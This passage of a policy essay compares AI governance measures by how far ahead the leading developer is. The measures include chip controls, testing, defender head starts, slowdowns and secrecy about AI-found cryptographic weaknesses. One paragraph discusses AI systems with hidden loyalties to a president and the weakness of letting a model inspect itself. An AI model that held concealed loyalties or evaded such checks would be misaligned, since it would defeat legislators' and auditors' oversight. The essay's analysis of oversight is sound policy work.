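Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model doesn't require guessing who will lead, but a government can only stop releases within its reach. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons to protect itself too. Nearly all the developers near the frontier are now American or Chinese, so two governments could cover most of them. If fifty developers in twenty countries reached the frontier, everyone could download whatever the most permissive of those countries allowed to be released. The plan therefore depends much more on how many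 countries have strong developers than on the size of anyone's lead.

### Chips and distillation

Chip controls depend on the United States and its allies controlling the supply of advanced chips, not on which American company is ahead. Control of that supply changes far more slowly than the benchmark rankings. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than America's without American hardware.

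The controls delay followers but don't stop them. Suppose they halve the compute that a Chinese developer can use for training. If efficiency triples every year, the developer reaches each level of capability about seven and a half months later. If it also triples its spending on compute every year, the delay is just under four months. That is about the gap between open and closed models in 2026, so the controls could matter a good deal when the race is close. But smuggling and renting chips in other countries weaken the controls, and Moonshot got close to the front despite them.

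Export controls on chips may also have an unwelcome side effect. If Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they are short of chips, as Dean Ball thinks, the controls make China less likely to overtake the United States, which is Amodei's main fear, but make its developers more likely to give capable models to everybody, which he also fears, though less.

Even if the lead disappeared, chip controls would still have some effect, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of an equally good model. Action against distillation would have almost no effect, since followers can gain little from copying a model no better than their own. Such action is most useful when one closed developer is clearly ahead and others are using its model's answers to catch up. American officials think this is happening. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot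 distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, and in September the NSA and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms. If anyone could download the best model, its developer could not prevent distillation by banning accounts.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. It later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest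 hacking abilities at first.

Any developer in the lead can do this, so a change of leader matters little. But defenders need time to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it before attackers have a comparable model, so a shorter lead matters a lot. Suppose finding and fixing a flaw takes two months and a hospital takes four more to install the fix. If attackers get a comparable model after five months, which is roughly how long GLM-5.3 took, the hospital is exposed for a month.

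The head start ends as soon as any developer offers a comparable model without restrictions. OpenAI's similar model did not end it in April, because OpenAI also planned to restrict access. A less careful company with a similar model could have ended it within weeks.

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They said decisive action during this "defenders' window" could make computer systems much safer, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox the following month support the warning, although companies that sell AI for defence have a reason to encourage such preparation.

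A head start also gives the leader power over who is protected. Anthropic chose its partners, and if a water company in a small country isn't one of them, it has to wait for others to share what they find. A longer lead gives the chosen defenders more time, but it also makes being left out worse.

### Slowing down alone

A leader that is worried about its own models could slow down to make them safer. How much time it can gain this way depends only on its lead, at least if its rivals carry on as before. Suppose it is L months ahead and continues at a fraction v of its old speed. The next developer catches up after

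L ÷ (1 − v) months

The leader loses a fraction 1 − v of its usual progress in each of those months, so by then it is L months behind where it would have been. With a lead of four months, the possibilities look like this:

| Leader's speed | Time until the rival catches up | Progress the leader makes, in months at the old speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 4 months | 0 | 4 months |
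| Half | 8 months | 4 | 4 months |
| Three quarters | 16 months | 12 | 4 months |

A leader can therefore choose when to use its time, and should probably save it for the most dangerous stage, but can't get more of it.

Followers may learn enough from the leader's releases that they slow down when it does, which would change this result. If the leader halves its speed and its rival, with less to copy, drops to three quarters of its previous speed, the rival needs 16 months to catch up, and the delay doubles to eight months. Followers are more likely to slow down if they mostly imitate the leader than if they have ideas of their own.

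The American leaders are only weeks apart, so one that slowed down alone would gain a few weeks at most before a rival caught up. If they all slowed down, they could gain about four months before the best open-weight model caught up. A government could order them to slow down, but its order would not bind developers in other countries.

Many people who build these models want something broader. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that the signatories include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company. Their request for these tools doesn't commit anyone to a pause.

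An agreement that binds followers would still work if the leader changed or if there were no leader. It requires governments to be able to check what other countries' developers are doing, which gets harder as the number of developers grows. A clear leader may also be the least willing to sign because it has the most to give up, while evenly matched developers would give up no advantage over their rivals.

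### A trade with the leading companies

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the leading companies could face legal trouble for agreeing to slow down or even for sharing too much about threats. They have asked Congress for a "safe harbor" that would let them cooperate on security, including against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this on the condition that companies using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

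The Manhattan Institute wants to replace Chinese open models with American ones. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. The institute cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has hidden a harmful instruction in any model.

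The proposal works only if the American companies have a lead. Each model they publish has to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to release, and weak enough that customers keep paying for the company's best model. The think tank admits that this range is narrow. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model in early December 2026 matched a closed model only three months old, so a useful American release would have had to beat that open-weight model. A model that strong might fail the safety evaluation because of its hacking ability. If Chinese open models caught up, an American company would have to give away its best model to compete.

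Competitors allowed to cooperate could also misuse the exemption to agree on prices or to refuse the same customers. Regular open releases would partly protect those customers by giving them a recent model to fall back on.

### Sharing access to prevent a seizure of power

To stop a small group from having the most capable model to itself, a government could require whichever company has that model to give the same version, at the same time, to the legislature, the courts, independent auditors and several agencies. The rule would not have to name a company.

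An access requirement would have to include models that the company uses only internally, because those create the largest gaps. Including them matters most when one developer has a long lead, but the requirement is also hardest to enforce then, since outsiders may not know that the models exist. With a short lead, a legislature could buy a nearly equal model from a competitor and use it to check the leader's model for hidden loyalties, which is safer than asking a model to inspect itself. If there were no lead, access would cost little, and the main shortage would be of people who knew how to use it.

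According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the best models for dangerous behaviour. If Congress suspected that a president's AI systems were loyal to him personally, it would have to hire its own experts, trust the developer or rely on the NSA, which reports to the president.

### Can a few companies keep a discovery secret?

A dispute in December 2026 tested whether the leading firms can keep a discovery to themselves. It concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic had published in July, described two weaknesses that Mythos Preview found. One affected HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. The attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, and the designers withdrew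 HAWK from an American standards competition the next day. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems yet, so publishing the weakness did no harm.

Later discoveries affected cryptography that people use. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a more limited request, which would let small, tightly defined teams continue the research in close coordination with the NSA.

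On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer standards don't share these weaknesses, and the companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

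The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts this kind of caution about publishing but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies, so slowing legitimate research would leave defenders less prepared without stopping their adversaries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which quoted her, would prefer that the government not halt their work. But two companies found such weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which supports her argument because a third could do the same.

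The warning may itself help rival developers, who now know from the NSA and two AI companies that such weaknesses exist and are worth paying to find. Keeping quiet would have hidden this from them, but it would also have given banks and hospitals no reason to hurry. A government that wants people to defend themselves therefore has to reveal some of what it knows.

Secrecy can still give organisations time to replace old encryption if the leaders are far enough ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption methods in the first half of 2027, up to a year after their talks with the government began in the summer of 2026. That is longer than almost all the published lags between open and closed models. The lag is probably longer for these discoveries, because the companies made them with unreleased models. But most organisations have less money and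 expertise than OpenAI, and many will take longer to switch. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can also read them later, once a method of breaking the old encryption becomes available.

### Defences that need no leader

The NSA could tell people to switch because the replacement already existed. The US standards agency NIST had finalised three post-quantum methods in 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the old ones. NIST was preparing for quantum computers, but the new methods also protect against the weaknesses that AI found. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, explains that cryptographers expect their methods to fail eventually and plan replacements in advance.

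Some defences work wherever a threat comes from. Updated software makes a hospital safer from attacks by an American model, a Chinese one or a human hacker. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would help against a virus whether it came from a laboratory or from nature. Institutional safeguards can also work whichever firm supplies the AI. A law that says whom an army's robots must obey when the president and the courts disagree applies to robots from any supplier, and a bank that keeps enough trained staff to make its own lending decisions can stop using AI if it has to.

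These measures don't require a lead, but they take time, which a lead can provide. A four-month lag is almost useless if nobody has started building the vaccine factories. Governments can't count on the leading developer to provide enough warning, so they would have to start on the slowest defences before any model has the dangerous ability.

| Policy | Long lead | Short lead | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
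| Rules for the leading developers only | Cover most of the danger | Cover it for a few months | Miss many capable models |
| Tests for every capable model | Few developers to test | Need the followers' governments to join | Need every government with a strong developer |
| Chip controls | Help to preserve the lead | Delay followers by months | Limit how many copies rivals can run |
| Action against distillation | Most useful | Some use | Almost no use |
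| Early access for defenders | Time for most fixes | Time for quick fixes | No head start |
| Slowdown by the leader alone | Gains as much time as the lead | Gains weeks or months | Gains nothing |
| Slowdown that binds everyone | Leader may refuse | Works if governments can check | Works if governments can check |
| Antitrust exemption for open releases | Room for a useful release | Very little room | Companies must give away their best model |
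| Shared access for public institutions | Most needed, hardest to enforce | Rivals can supply a substitute | Skilled staff are the main limit |
| Secrecy about discoveries | Could last for years | Lasts for months | Fails quickly |
| Stronger networks, vaccines and institutions | Work, with time to prepare | Work if begun early | Work only if already in place |
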